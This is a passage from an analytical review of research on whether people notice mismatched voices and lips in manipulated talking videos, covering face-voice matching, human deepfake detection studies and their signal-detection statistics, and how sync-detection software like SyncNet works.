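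Brannon and colleagues studied how professionals dub, using 320 hours of television and the German and Spanish dubs of some of it. They concluded that a natural voice and a good translation matter more than the dubbing literature assumes, and that matching the lips matters less. Their evidence concerns the priorities of dubbing teams, who may accept a poor match because a better one would harm the translation too much.

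Engineers who build video and sound generators tend to take the opposite view of viewers' abilities. In the survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026), Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues write that human sensitivity to lip-sync is "unusually sharp". They put the tolerance at about one frame and say people detect a mouth shape that does not fit the speech far more readily than any other misalignment. They cite no experiment for this.

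The one-frame figure is hard to reconcile with the timing measurements. The average viewer in the broadcasters' tests did not notice sound that was one frame early or three frames late. One frame may be a sensible target for an engineer who wants to satisfy the most demanding viewers, but most people are less sensitive than that.

Whether people notice wrong mouth shapes depends on how many there are. If a casual viewer noticed only one conflicting syllable in ten, a forgery with a single wrong syllable would have a 90% chance of passing. If a whole sentence were wrong and contained 20 conflicts, each with an independent chance of being noticed, the viewer would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice the chances are not independent, since someone looking at the speaker's eyes may miss all 20. But the calculation shows how people can usually notice a replaced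 speech and still miss most replaced words.

It also matters whether people judge one clip or compare several. *MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that adds faint noise to a voice recording, so that software that animates a portrait from the recording produces badly matched lips. In a study, 100 participants compared videos made with this program and three rival methods, and picked the one with the most noticeable lip-sync mismatch. They picked the MUTE video 78% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

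That is strong evidence that people can see gross mismatches. In one of the researchers' two test sets, animations made from untreated recordings scored about 5.7 on an automatic measure of lip-sync, and those made from MUTE recordings scored about 1.3. But all four methods lowered this score, so participants had no properly synchronised version to confuse with the worst one. The researchers also did not ask participants whether any single video was wrong, and a person can choose the worst of four clips while thinking that all four would pass.

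Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much a comparison helps. If a judge sees one real and one manipulated clip together and has to say which is manipulated, the expected share of correct answers is

P(correct) = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z, and turns a point on the bell curve back into a percentage. With their d' of about 1.0, the observers who caught only 35% of lip-sync deepfakes in the study by Zong and colleagues should pick the deepfake out of a pair about 76% of the time. The comparison removes their leaning towards "real", since one of the two clips has to be the fake, and it provides a genuine example to measure the other against. A reviewer with one suspect video has neither advantage.

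So Sharma and colleagues are probably right about mouth movements that are wrong throughout a clip, and right that people can rank bad lip-sync. The experiments don't support extending these conclusions to a few altered words in a single video.

### Matching an unfamiliar voice to an unfamiliar face

Even when the words fit the lips, a viewer may notice that the voice does not suit the face. When people rate faces and voices separately, their ratings of a person's age, masculinity or femininity, health, height and weight tend to agree, according to earlier work cited by Smith, Dunn and colleagues (2016) in *Matching novel face and voice identity using static and dynamic facial images*. Because a child's voice on an old man would be easy to spot, experimenters usually test harder cases, in which all the candidates are of the same sex and ethnicity and similar in age.

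Much of the debate about matching faces to voices has been over whether the face needs to move. A moving face might reveal a way of speaking, such as mumbling or careful pronunciation, that people can also hear in the voice. Smith, Dunn and colleagues compared still and moving faces in experiments that arranged the faces and voices differently. In the first, 82 people either heard a voice and then saw two faces one after the other, or saw a face and then heard two voices. The face and the voice always spoke different sentences, so lip-reading could not help. People did better than chance with moving faces but not with still ones.

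Memory could explain this result, because people may find a still face harder to remember while they wait for the next one. Smith, Dunn and colleagues then played each voice together with a face. Participants still had to compare two of these pairs, one after the other, and again they did better than chance only when the faces moved. When they instead heard a voice and then saw two still faces side by side, they did better than chance.

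Huestegge (2019), in *Matching Unfamiliar Voices to Static and Dynamic Faces*, removed the wait between voice and faces by playing the voice while two faces were on the screen. Participants could look and listen until they decided. The error rate was 23.5% with still faces and 24.3% with moving ones, so movement made practically no difference.

The experiment's design inflated the 76% accuracy. The same 14 actors appeared repeatedly across 172 trials, so participants could work out some answers by elimination. If voice A first came with faces X and Y and later with faces Y and Z, it had to belong to Y. Huestegge designed the trials this way to identify people who were not paying attention, and she excluded seven participants who did no better than chance. Some of them may have been attentive but unable to match faces to voices. The comparison between still and moving faces is more reliable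 than the 76% figure because both groups could learn in the same way.

The result that casts the most doubt on people's ability to match faces and voices comes from *Explaining face-voice matching decisions* (Lavan, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Its 108 participants saw one face, heard one voice, and decided whether the two belonged to the same person. This is closer to a reviewer's task than choosing between two candidates is. The researchers used 28 speakers and removed hair and clothing from the pictures. Separate groups saw a still face, a moving face, only the moving mouth, or a moving face with the mouth covered.

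Average accuracy was between 52% and 57% in all four groups. A simple test comparing participants' averages with 50% put every group above chance, but it doesn't account for the choice of speakers. A few speakers who happen to look the way they sound can raise every participant's score, and a different set of speakers might not have that effect. When Lavan and colleagues allowed for this variation, none of the groups was distinguishable from chance. Even without that correction, 57% corresponds to a d' of only about 0.35 for a judge who favors neither answer.

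| Experiment | What people compared | Still faces | Moving faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Dunn and colleagues, first | one face with two voices, or one voice with two faces, all in turn | chance | above chance |
| Smith, Dunn and colleagues, second | two face-voice pairs, in turn | chance | above chance |
| Smith, Dunn and colleagues, third | one voice, then two faces side by side | above chance | not tested |
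| Huestegge | one voice and two faces, all at once | 76% | 76% |
| Lavan and colleagues | one face and one voice, in turn | chance | chance |

The speakers probably account for much of the disagreement. In an experiment by Mavica and Barenholtz that used 64 speakers, accuracy ranged from 35% for some speakers to 70% for others. At 35%, viewers consistently preferred the wrong face. A forger who can choose among many voices can pick one that suits the face better than the real voice does.

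Participants' answers in these experiments were not random, even when their accuracy was at chance. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, people tended to accept that a face and a voice belonged together, and Lavan and colleagues found that this tendency changed with what was visible of the face. A general tendency to answer "same person" helps anyone who puts a stranger's voice on a video, because viewers start by assuming that the voice is genuine.

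### Having both face and voice

A reviewer often has a verified recording of the speaker to compare with the suspect one. In *Face and voice identity matching accuracy is not improved by multimodal identity information*, Smith, Ritchie and colleagues (2024) tested whether a recording with both face and voice helps more than a silent one. They used clips of 48 Australian and Canadian celebrities who were unlikely to be known in Britain.

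In the first experiment, 199 people decided whether two clips, each two to three seconds long, came from the same person. Some compared two silent faces, and others compared two voices. In the remaining groups, one of the two clips had both face and voice. When the clips came from different people, the experimenters chose two who fitted the same description, such as a young woman with dark hair.

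| Comparison | Correct |
|---|---|
| face with face | 79% |
| face with face and voice | 78% |
| voice with voice | 66% |
| voice with face and voice | 65% |

The extra information made no difference. In a further test, people did no better with two clips that each had both face and voice than with two silent faces. This result is more surprising, because they could compare the faces and the voices separately and combine the evidence. They may have relied on the face, which is the more informative of the two.

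Comparing a suspect video with a genuine recording is therefore useful but far from reliable. Even with ordinary footage of real people, viewers got about one in five face comparisons and one in three voice comparisons wrong. They might do better with longer clips or with less carefully chosen look-alikes. People who were better at matching voices to faces were also better at matching voices to voices, so the face may help them judge a voice, though not enough to raise the average score.

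### When the viewer knows the speaker

All these participants were judging strangers. Someone who knows the speaker can compare the voice with the one they remember instead of guessing from the face how it should sound. Most of the evidence on familiarity comes from studies of the McGurk effect, in which researchers used the strength of the illusion to measure how far people treat a face and a voice as belonging together.

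When Green and colleagues dubbed men's voices onto women's faces, many people still experienced the illusion even though the mismatch was obvious. Ma and Schnupp (2023), in *The unity hypothesis revisited*, suggest that precise timing is the reason. Under the causal-inference model, two unrelated sources would rarely be so well synchronised, so the brain keeps treating the voice and face as one source. Noticing a wrong voice therefore does not stop the lips from affecting what people hear.

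Familiarity weakens the illusion. Walker and colleagues paired faces with other people's voices, and participants who knew the person they saw experienced the illusion less often. With unfamiliar faces, it made no difference whether the voice was of the same sex as the face. That study compared different groups, and susceptibility varies widely between people, so Ma and Schnupp tested the same participants before and after they became familiar with a speaker. Participants first judged syllables from a face paired with a voice of the opposite sex. They then saw the face with its own voice, and finally judged the mismatched version again, with the correct pairing as a reminder. The illusion became significantly less frequent, even though the experiment lasted only about half an hour.

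Everyone in that experiment went through the familiarisation, so repetition alone could have produced some of the change, although in McGurk and MacDonald's own experience the illusion does not fade. A weaker illusion is also only indirect evidence that people would notice a forgery. The result does fit the common-sense expectation that using a stranger's voice is riskier for a forger when the audience knows the victim, but voice cloning removes most of that risk.

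### Emotional mismatch

A voice can fit both the face and the words but convey the wrong emotion, as when a panicked voice comes from a calm face. Smith, Ritchie and colleagues cite evidence that faces and voices carry overlapping information about emotion, so the two can contradict each other. Dubbing actors appear to avoid such contradictions. Brannon and colleagues found that the original soundtrack influenced the dubbed one in ways that went beyond the translated words, which may mean that actors reproduce the emphasis and emotion of the first performance.

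These findings concern what faces and voices express, and they do not show how often viewers notice a conflict. Genuine recordings contain emotional mismatches too, because people often keep a straight face while their voice shakes, or smile when they are angry.

### From dubbed syllables to forged video

The syllable experiments used real mouths that clearly formed the wrong sound. Lip-sync software tries to form the right one, and where it fails, the mouth may look vague rather than plainly wrong. This probably helps the forger, because an indistinct mouth is compatible with more sounds. Lalonde and Werner's participants noticed fewer mismatches when the visible consonant was hard to identify. Generated mouths can be very indistinct. In *Impact of visual mouth image presentation on speech perception in noise* (2026), 13 people with normal hearing could lip-read 28% of words from video of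 a real woman but only 3% from an animated male avatar. The avatar was not a deepfake, and two different speakers would differ somewhat anyway, but a mouth can evidently seem to be talking while showing almost nothing about the words.

The experiments on voices have a similar gap because they used recordings of real people, not cloned speech. They tested whether people could match a voice to a face, and a cloned voice will normally suit the face it accompanies. An artificial sound or an odd rhythm might give a clone away, but participants did not have to listen for either. Chance-level matching is therefore weak evidence of how well people detect cloned speech, although it suggests that they will rarely catch a well-chosen human impersonator by comparing the voice with the face.

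Isolated syllables also have no meaning, and the sentences in the matching experiments were deliberately uninformative. Viewers of a real forgery, however, can consider whether the person would say such a thing. Someone might have doubted the Mumbai clip because a French president would be unlikely to insult an air force that buys French jets. That judgment relies on knowledge of politics, and the viewer could have made it from a transcript.

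## Detection experiments: how often people spot manipulated talking videos

In detection experiments, people can use any sign that a video is fake, such as a blurred chin, a flat voice or an unlikely sentence, as well as lips that do not match the words. Reported accuracy ranges from about chance to nearly 90%. Much of that variation probably comes from how researchers chose the clips and ran the test.

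### Averages over many experiments

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They included only studies of high-quality deepfakes.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
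| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Because every interval includes 50%, the pooled data do not rule out guessing. Diel and colleagues titled an earlier version of the paper *As good as chance* for this reason, but that conclusion is too strong. The intervals do not show that people were guessing, and the one for sound, which reaches 83%, rules out very little.

They also pooled 62 results as odds and got 0.64, or 64 correct answers for every 100 wrong ones. That is an accuracy of 39% (0.64 / 1.64), clearly below chance. The two averages are compatible if the odds describe only the fakes. Viewers who lean towards answering "real" miss many fakes but accept most real clips, so they can score 39% on fakes and still score above 50% overall.

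In the experiments that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, people asked directly whether a clip was fake were right between 57.6% and 75.4% of the time on average. Diel and colleagues' pooled figure for video is at the bottom of that range, perhaps because they left out poor forgeries and included more recent work. In one of the reviewed experiments, viewers caught 91.3% of face swaps but only 52.6% of lip-sync deepfakes, and accepted 78.6% of real videos as real. These rates give a d' of about 2.2 for face swaps and 0.9 for lip-sync.

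The question researchers ask also affects the result. In one experiment, researchers showed participants a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump and asked whether Obama had really said it. About 51% correctly answered that he had not, 16% believed he had, and 33% were unsure. A yes-or-no test would have forced the unsure third to choose an answer.

Participants were also asked different questions, which helps explain why detection without warning ranged from 0% to 83.5%. When participants in one study were asked to guess its aim, nobody voiced any suspicion. In another study, viewers were asked to comment on the video, and they mentioned visual flaws in 83.5% of poor face swaps and 44.4% of good ones.

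Studies that use the same collection of videos can get conflicting results. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes three earlier studies that used videos from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition for detection software. In one, people did clearly better than chance on 166 of these videos. Köbis and colleagues used 11 of the 166 and found that people did no better than chance. Lovato and colleagues asked participants how likeable the content was before asking whether the person was real, and participants were right 51% of the time.

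### A survey built like a news feed

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tried to reproduce the conditions in which people come across fakes online. They had 1,276 people in North America scroll through images, sound recordings, silent videos and talking videos. They asked participants to go at their usual browsing speed and reminded them three times. Participants could replay clips, which lasted five or six seconds. They were never told how many were fake or whether their answers were right.

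Overall accuracy was 51.2%. Participants accepted 64.6% of authentic items and caught 38.8% of those with synthetic content. These rates give a c of about 0.33, which indicates a bias towards answering "real", and a d' of about 0.09, which means that participants could hardly tell the two kinds apart even after allowing for that bias. About half of the judgments were of still images, so the overall figures are not a good guide to talking videos.

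Accuracy for talking videos was slightly higher, at 54.5%, but this number is hard to interpret because Cooke and colleagues do not explain how they scored the answers. Participants chose from four options: all authentic, only the sound synthetic, only the picture synthetic, or both synthetic. If only the exact answer counted as correct, random guessing would score 25%, and 54.5% would be a fairly good result. If any of the three "synthetic" answers counted as correct for a fake clip, random guessing would score about 55%, because 23 of the 38 clips were fake.

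The same problem affects their comparison of clips with and without sound. One group watched 30 videos with the soundtrack and was 55.9% accurate, while another watched them without it and was 50.7% accurate. Using the same videos makes this a better comparison than most, but the silent versions had only two possible answers, so the number of options changed along with the sound.

Participants correctly classified 49% of the clips in which both sound and picture were synthetic, but only 43.4% of those with a synthetic picture and authentic sound. Cooke and colleagues suggest that a fully synthetic clip has more places where a flaw can show. This is plausible, but the comparison used only eight fully synthetic clips and 15 partly synthetic ones, and they were different videos. A couple of unusually poor forgeries among the eight could have produced the whole difference.

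### Presidential speeches as text, sound and video

Groh and colleagues found much better detection when the speakers were Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In their first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fabricated. Each speech appeared in a randomly chosen format, from a bare transcript to a full video. They also put the test online, where 41,313 people found it on their own.

| Format | Recruited participants | Online visitors |
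|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% |
| Sound only | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% |

The figures for silent video among visitors and for sound only in both groups include versions with subtitles. People judged poorly from the words alone, and the visitors who read transcripts did worse than guessing. Hearing the speech helped far more than seeing it without sound. Adding the picture to the sound raised accuracy by only another five to nine percentage points.

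The voice also affected detection in the second experiment, in which 302 people judged videos with sound. Groh and colleagues made two versions of each of 16 deepfakes, one with a voice actor and one with a text-to-speech program trained on the presidents' voices. Participants caught 83% of the versions with an actor and 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and accepted 86% of the real speeches as real. The d' was therefore about 2.0 for the actor's voice and 1.7 for the synthetic one. Since the speeches were the same, the synthetic voice probably explains why more of those fakes passed.

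These results are far above the near-chance accuracy that Cooke and colleagues report. Participants in the first experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and got feedback after every answer, but those in the second had neither advantage and still did well. In another experiment, changing the share of fabricated speeches from 20% to 80% had no statistically significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones. Familiarity with the speakers is a more likely explanation for the difference. Americans have heard Trump and Biden speak for years, and Somoray and colleagues cite two studies in which people who knew the person in a video were better at spotting a deepfake. Viewers who have never heard the speaker would probably do worse.

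### Crowd workers and supervised viewers

Two studies from 2026 tested people on ordinary talking videos without warning them of the forgery methods, and gave opposite impressions of how well people spot manipulation. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) paid 240 online workers to judge four videos each. Half of the 960 judgments were of clips from AV-Deepfake1M, the collection of one-word edits by Cai and colleagues, and half were of clips from the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC), a collection from 2022. In each set, a quarter of the videos were authentic. The rest had altered sound, an altered picture or both, in equal numbers.

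Pasternak and colleagues tested people in person. Their 31 hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time.

| | Soprano, AV-Deepfake1M | Soprano, TMC | Pasternak, hearing participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed | 54.7% | 36.7% | 12.9% |
| Real clips called fake | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| d' | 0.64 | 1.10 | 2.35 |
| c | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typical clip length | 7 seconds | 56 seconds | 11 or 23 seconds |
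| Share of clips that were fake | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Clips per person | 4 | 4 | 30 |

The d' and c values for the crowd workers follow from their error rates. Part of the difference in raw accuracy comes from the mix of clips. With three fakes for every real clip, the workers' individual answers were right about 53% and 67% of the time. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the same error rates would give about 61% and 70%, which still leaves a large gap.

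The length of the edit probably explains much of the difference for AV-Deepfake1M. A seven-second clip from that collection typically has only one altered word. In a face swap by Pasternak and colleagues, the false face appears in every frame, so the viewer has at least 11 seconds to notice it. The crowd workers also had trouble agreeing on where the AV-Deepfake1M edits were. Soprano and colleagues asked them to mark the moment of the manipulation, then counted how many marks fell within 5% of the video's length from the median mark. In the typical AV-Deepfake1M clip a third of the marks did, compared with three quarters for TMC. The comparison favors longer clips, because 5% is about a third of a second in a seven-second clip and nearly three seconds in a 56-second one.

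Clip length alone explains less. The TMC videos were the longest, and workers still missed more than a third of the fakes. A longer video gives viewers more evidence only if they keep paying attention, and workers paid a fixed fee have a reason to hurry. In a pilot with eight videos per person, Soprano and colleagues found signs that longer assignments led to more missed fakes, so they cut the number to four.

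The fakes in the supervised study should have been harder to spot because they were made with newer software. Pasternak and colleagues used programs available in early 2025, while the two collections the crowd workers saw date from 2022 and 2023. Pasternak and colleagues also generated more than 1,000 candidate clips and discarded those with obvious faults, such as flicker, visible seams around the face, distorted mouths or lips out of sync with the sound. Ten people then checked the remaining clips in a pilot. Without this selection, participants would presumably have caught even more than 87%.

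It is a little surprising that they caught so many fakes that had already passed such a check. This may be partly because the researchers used only one program for each type of manipulation. Someone who sees 15 fakes from the same four programs could begin to recognise a program's typical flaws, even without feedback, while a crowd worker who sees four videos has little chance to. The fakes may also have been less convincing than the best available in 2025, since the researchers chose open-source programs they could run themselves.

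Supervision is another likely cause. Participants in the study by Pasternak and colleagues sat with a researcher for about an hour and had to explain every answer. Soprano and colleagues did not tell workers to switch on the sound before the first video, and acknowledge that some may have started with it muted. But muting can't be the main reason for the misses, because workers missed a smaller share of the AV-Deepfake1M clips with only the sound altered (45.0%) than of those with only the picture altered (58.3%).

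Participants in the supervised study could also replay clips, which may have helped. But Cooke and colleagues allowed replays too, and their participants did little better than guessing. Being able to replay a clip is also little help to someone who is browsing quickly.

None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each one affected the results. The high score shows what attentive people can do with a few kinds of fully manipulated clip. A platform that relies on hurried workers to find small edits would get results closer to the crowd's. Taking the majority verdict of ten workers missed an even larger share of the fakes than individual workers did.

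### Blaming the wrong channel

When the crowd workers called a video fake, they also had to say whether the sound, the picture or both had been altered, and they were often wrong. Among the AV-Deepfake1M fakes they detected, they correctly identified altered sound in 50.0% of cases and an altered picture in 42.0%. When both were altered, they said so only 19.1% of the time and chose the sound alone 51.1% of the time.

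The results for TMC are odder. Workers called 86 of the 120 showings of clips with altered sound fake, but they blamed the sound alone only once and the picture alone 62 times. When both the sound and the picture were altered, 62.0% of those who noticed a manipulation blamed the sound.

Viewers may confuse the channels because a mismatch does not show which track someone altered. In an audio splice, they may notice that the mouth makes the wrong movements and blame the picture, even though it is genuine. This would not explain why they named altered sound so rarely, however. If they had chosen at random among the three answers, they would have named it about 29 times in 86. Another possible explanation is a mix-up in the labels supplied with the collection, which Soprano and colleagues relied on.

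A reviewer can therefore be right that a video is fake but wrong about whether the sound, the picture or both were manipulated. This matters if the reviewer then sends only the part they suspect to an expert.

### Which channel the viewer can use

Pasternak and colleagues also tested 15 hard-of-hearing people, 17 deaf people without cochlear implants, and 17 people who use these implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. The groups differed most when the forger had changed only the sound.

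| Group | Altered sound caught | Altered picture caught | Both altered, caught | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% | 11.2% |
| Hard of hearing | 90.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% | 28.9% |
| Cochlear implant | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 26.7% |
| Deaf | 41.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 33.3% |

Deaf participants judged 41.2% of the clips with altered sound to be fake, but they said the same of 33.3% of real clips. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that they could detect these forgeries. When the picture was altered too, they did about as well as the other participants.

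Each participant saw only two clips with altered sound, so the deaf group made just 34 judgments about them. Even so, the drop from 90% to 41% is too large to be due to chance, and it has an obvious cause.

A deaf viewer who cannot hear a false sentence can still be deceived by it when captions or an interpreter pass on the words without the odd sound of the voice. Pasternak and colleagues did not show captions, so their experiment does not measure how often this happens. They suggest that captions could also help, for example by noting that a voice sounds distorted or does not match the speaker.

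Deaf participants, who could not use the sound, caught 85.0% of the fakes with both sound and picture altered, so the picture alone must usually be enough to identify these fakes. Hearing participants caught 87.1% of the same type, which suggests that hearing the voice added little or nothing.

### Growing doubt about real speech

People can also mistake genuine recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong studied this in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), using an online game in which players hear a voice and decide whether it is real. They compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players with those from a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players.

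| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d' | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The 2021 hit rate is typical of its time. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found that 529 listeners spotted 73% of speech deepfakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin. In the 2026 game, players caught almost as many fakes as before, but they mistook many more real recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of speech in general, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

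The first half of that conclusion fits the numbers. If half the clips are real, players answered "fake" about 50% of the time in 2021 and 54% in 2026. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the criterion, c, from zero to slightly below zero, which means players now need less evidence to call a voice fake.

Players in 2026 were also worse at telling the clips apart than those in 2021. If only their criterion had changed, they would have caught more fakes as well, because a suspicious listener calls everything fake more often. With the d' of 2021 and the false-alarm rate of 2026, the hit rate would have risen to about 80%, but it fell slightly. The players' extra suspicion hid their weaker discrimination by keeping the hit rate up. With a d' of 0.92 and no bias towards answering "fake", they would have judged about 68% of both the real and the fake speech correctly.

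Better speech generators are a likely reason for the lower d'. The 2021 game used 13 generators, while the 2026 game used 138, including commercial ones. Players caught the commercial generators' output only 61.3% of the time, compared with around 75% for some older types. The 2026 game also played difficult fakes more often than easy ones.

The change in real recordings is a more serious problem for the claim about trust. The real recordings used in 2026 came from three collections, at least one of which did not exist in 2021. If the new recordings were noisier or spoken more oddly, players might have rejected more of them without being more suspicious. Players also chose to take part, and people who seek out a game about fake voices may be warier than most. A firm conclusion would require playing the same recordings to comparable listeners in both years.

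The participants in Cooke and colleagues' study and the crowd workers in Soprano and colleagues' study leaned towards "real", so the lean towards "fake" is also not universal. The players saw no faces, so it is an open question whether their suspicion of voices carries over to talking videos.

### How far confidence can be trusted

A reviewer's confidence could make up for a modest average score if people were confident only when they were right. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants came fairly close to being confident only when they were right. They chose 4 or 5 on a five-point confidence scale in 78.2% of their judgments, and were wrong in 7.4% of those. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were wrong in 17.7% of their confident judgments.

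Confidence was most misleading when people lacked the relevant evidence. When only the sound was fake, 68.2% of the deaf participants' confident answers were wrong, compared with 3.6% for hearing participants. The figure for deaf participants is based on few answers, with a 95% interval of 47% to 84%. Even so, these viewers saw a real face with nothing wrong with it, and evidently did not treat the missing sound as a reason to be unsure.

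The hearing group's good calibration also depends on an assumption. To compare confidence with accuracy, Pasternak and colleagues converted the five points on the confidence scale into probabilities between 50% and 100%. Participants never stated these probabilities, and someone who chose 4 may not have meant 87.5%. The finding that confident answers were usually right does not depend on the conversion.

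Soprano and colleagues, however, cite two earlier studies in which viewers' confidence in their verdicts was a poor guide to whether they were right. People who told Cooke and colleagues they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, while those who said they were unfamiliar scored 51.1%. In the game run by Müller and Choong, players who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills had a small advantage of about four percentage points over the others.

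A specific reason for calling a clip fake is better evidence than a confident tone. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, participants mentioned faulty edges, such as a face that seemed pasted on, in 16.8% of judgments of manipulated clips and 3.0% of judgments of real ones, a more than fivefold difference. But people can also find such faults in genuine footage if they look hard enough. When participants mentioned edges while judging a real clip, they were right only 36.1% of the time.

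### How much of this is about mismatch

Most of these experiments do not test audio-visual mismatch separately from other clues. A viewer who correctly identifies a lip-sync deepfake may have noticed that the lips do not fit the words, or only that the teeth are blurred. The averages reported by Diel and colleagues and the range reported by Somoray and colleagues include detections based on any such clue.

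A forger who alters both the sound and the picture can make them match, but this adds a second place for flaws. People should catch fewer of these fakes than fakes with only one altered channel if they rely mainly on mismatch, and more if they rely mainly on flaws within each channel. The studies that allow this comparison found three different results.

| Share of fakes caught | Sound altered | Picture altered | Both altered |
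|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | not tested | 43.4% | 49% |
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 55.0% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Soprano and colleagues, TMC | 71.7% | 76.7% | 41.7% |
| Pasternak and colleagues, hearing | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% |

The TMC results seem to strongly support the idea that a mismatch between sound and picture helps people spot manipulation, but the strange pattern of blame in that collection is a reason for caution. The results of Cooke and colleagues suggest the opposite, though there is uncertainty about the scoring. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, the number of altered channels made little difference for hearing participants. In all of these comparisons, the clips also differ in ways other than whether sound and picture match.

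Groh and colleagues' experiments are useful because they showed the same speeches in different formats. Adding the picture to the sound raised accuracy from 81% to 86%, so on average, noticing a mismatch between the two added at most five percentage points to what people achieved from the voice alone. Some or all of that gain may come from flaws that viewers could see with the sound off. Another experiment put an actor's voice on real footage of the presidents, with the words unchanged. That comes closer to isolating a mismatch between voice and face, but people who know how Trump sounds can recognise the wrong voice without looking at him.

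The best indirect evidence that people notice mismatched lips comes from comparing voice conversion, which keeps the original timing, with text-to-speech, which does not. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, participants across all groups detected 87.8% of text-to-speech clips and 81.5% of voice conversion clips. They mentioned the fit between sound and picture in 45.3% of their explanations for text-to-speech clips, compared with 29.4% for voice conversion.

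However, many of these clips also had an altered picture, and the text-to-speech program may have produced a less natural voice. Participants gave their reasons only after deciding, so they may have cited synchrony as a plausible reason for a vague impression. The researchers had also removed every clip with noticeably mistimed lips, so the remaining mismatches were smaller than those in a careless forgery.

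To isolate the effect of mismatch, an experimenter would have to show people the same real face with the same cloned voice, once in sync with the lips and once out of sync, and ask whether each clip is fake. Any difference in their answers would then come from the synchronization alone. The timing experiments make this kind of comparison with genuine speech, but participants judge whether sound and picture are simultaneous, and someone can notice a delay and still believe the recording is real.

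## Head-to-head comparisons of people and automated detectors

Software can directly measure how well a voice matches a speaker's mouth movements, while people can be distracted by what the speaker is saying. But software is more accurate than people only in some studies. On some sets of clips, detectors make almost no mistakes and people make many. On others, people are right three times out of four and the average detector performs close to chance.

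### How software compares a voice with a mouth

A widely used early program is SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman, in *Out of time*, designed to correct timing errors in television. SyncNet works on windows of 0.2 seconds, or five frames of video. One neural network turns the five mouth pictures into a list of 256 numbers, and a second network does the same for the sound. Training pulls the two lists together when sound and picture match and pushes them apart when they don't. Apart from a constant, the penalty for one training pair is

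penalty = y × d² + (1 − y) × max(m − d, 0)²

Here d is the distance between the two lists, and y is 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for a false one. The margin m is the distance beyond which a false pair has no penalty. If m is 10, a genuine pair at distance 3 has a penalty of 9, a false pair at distance 3 has a penalty of 49, and a false pair at distance 12 has none.

Chung and Zisserman trained their networks without labeling clips by hand. They took about 600 hours of BBC news footage, assumed that most of it was in sync, and made false pairs by shifting the sound by up to two seconds within the same clip. Because the voice was the same in both kinds of pair, the networks had to learn timing rather than rely on who was speaking.

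To find the delay in a new clip, SyncNet measures the distance between each window of video and every window of sound up to a second earlier or later. It averages the distances for each offset over the clip and picks the offset with the smallest average. Its confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest one. A clip with a constant delay can have high confidence, because one offset fits much better than the rest. If the sound is unrelated to the mouth movements, no offset fits much better than the others and the confidence is near zero. Using one window, SyncNet found the offset 81% of the time, to within an error too small for people to notice. Using a whole clip, it did so more than 99% of the time.

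SyncNet averages its measurements across a clip, which makes it reliable but can hide short edits. A seven-second clip contains 171 overlapping windows, and a replaced word lasting 0.4 seconds overlaps only 14 of them, or about 8%. Lip-sync deepfakes are even harder to detect, because the software used to make them has already corrected the timing that SyncNet measures.

*A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation* (Nayak, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) compared SyncNet's scores with 6,930 ratings from 70 people. The clips came from podcasts by the former German chancellor Angela Merkel, with single speech sounds shifted by a few frames in either the picture or the sound. Larger shifts got lower scores from both SyncNet and the raters, but SyncNet heavily penalised small edits to the sound that people hardly minded.

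Nayak and colleagues could also make genuine clips fail. Pixel changes too small to see worsened the score by about as much as the difference between well and badly synchronised speech. Changes designed to improve the score did almost nothing, perhaps because genuine clips already score about as well as they can. Someone might therefore be able to discredit a real video this way. Because the test used genuine footage, it doesn't show whether a forger could use the same method to get a fake accepted.

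Newer detectors compare sound and mouth moment by moment before they average anything. The one that Zong and colleagues built, C-MIND, works as follows:

1. Software finds the face in each frame, crops out the mouth and converts it to a small gray picture. It also splits the sound into 80 frequency bands, 100 times a second.
2. One network encodes the mouth pictures as a series of number lists, and another encodes the sound.
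3. The program brings both series to the same length, so that each moment has one list for the sound, a, and one of equal size for the mouth, v.
4. For each moment, it joins four lists together: a, v, their product and the size of their difference.
5. It pools these joined lists over time into a single summary of fixed length.
6. A last network turns the summary into a score between 0 and 1, and any clip above a chosen cut-off counts as manipulated.

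In symbols, step 4 is

c = [a ; v ; a × v ; |a − v|]

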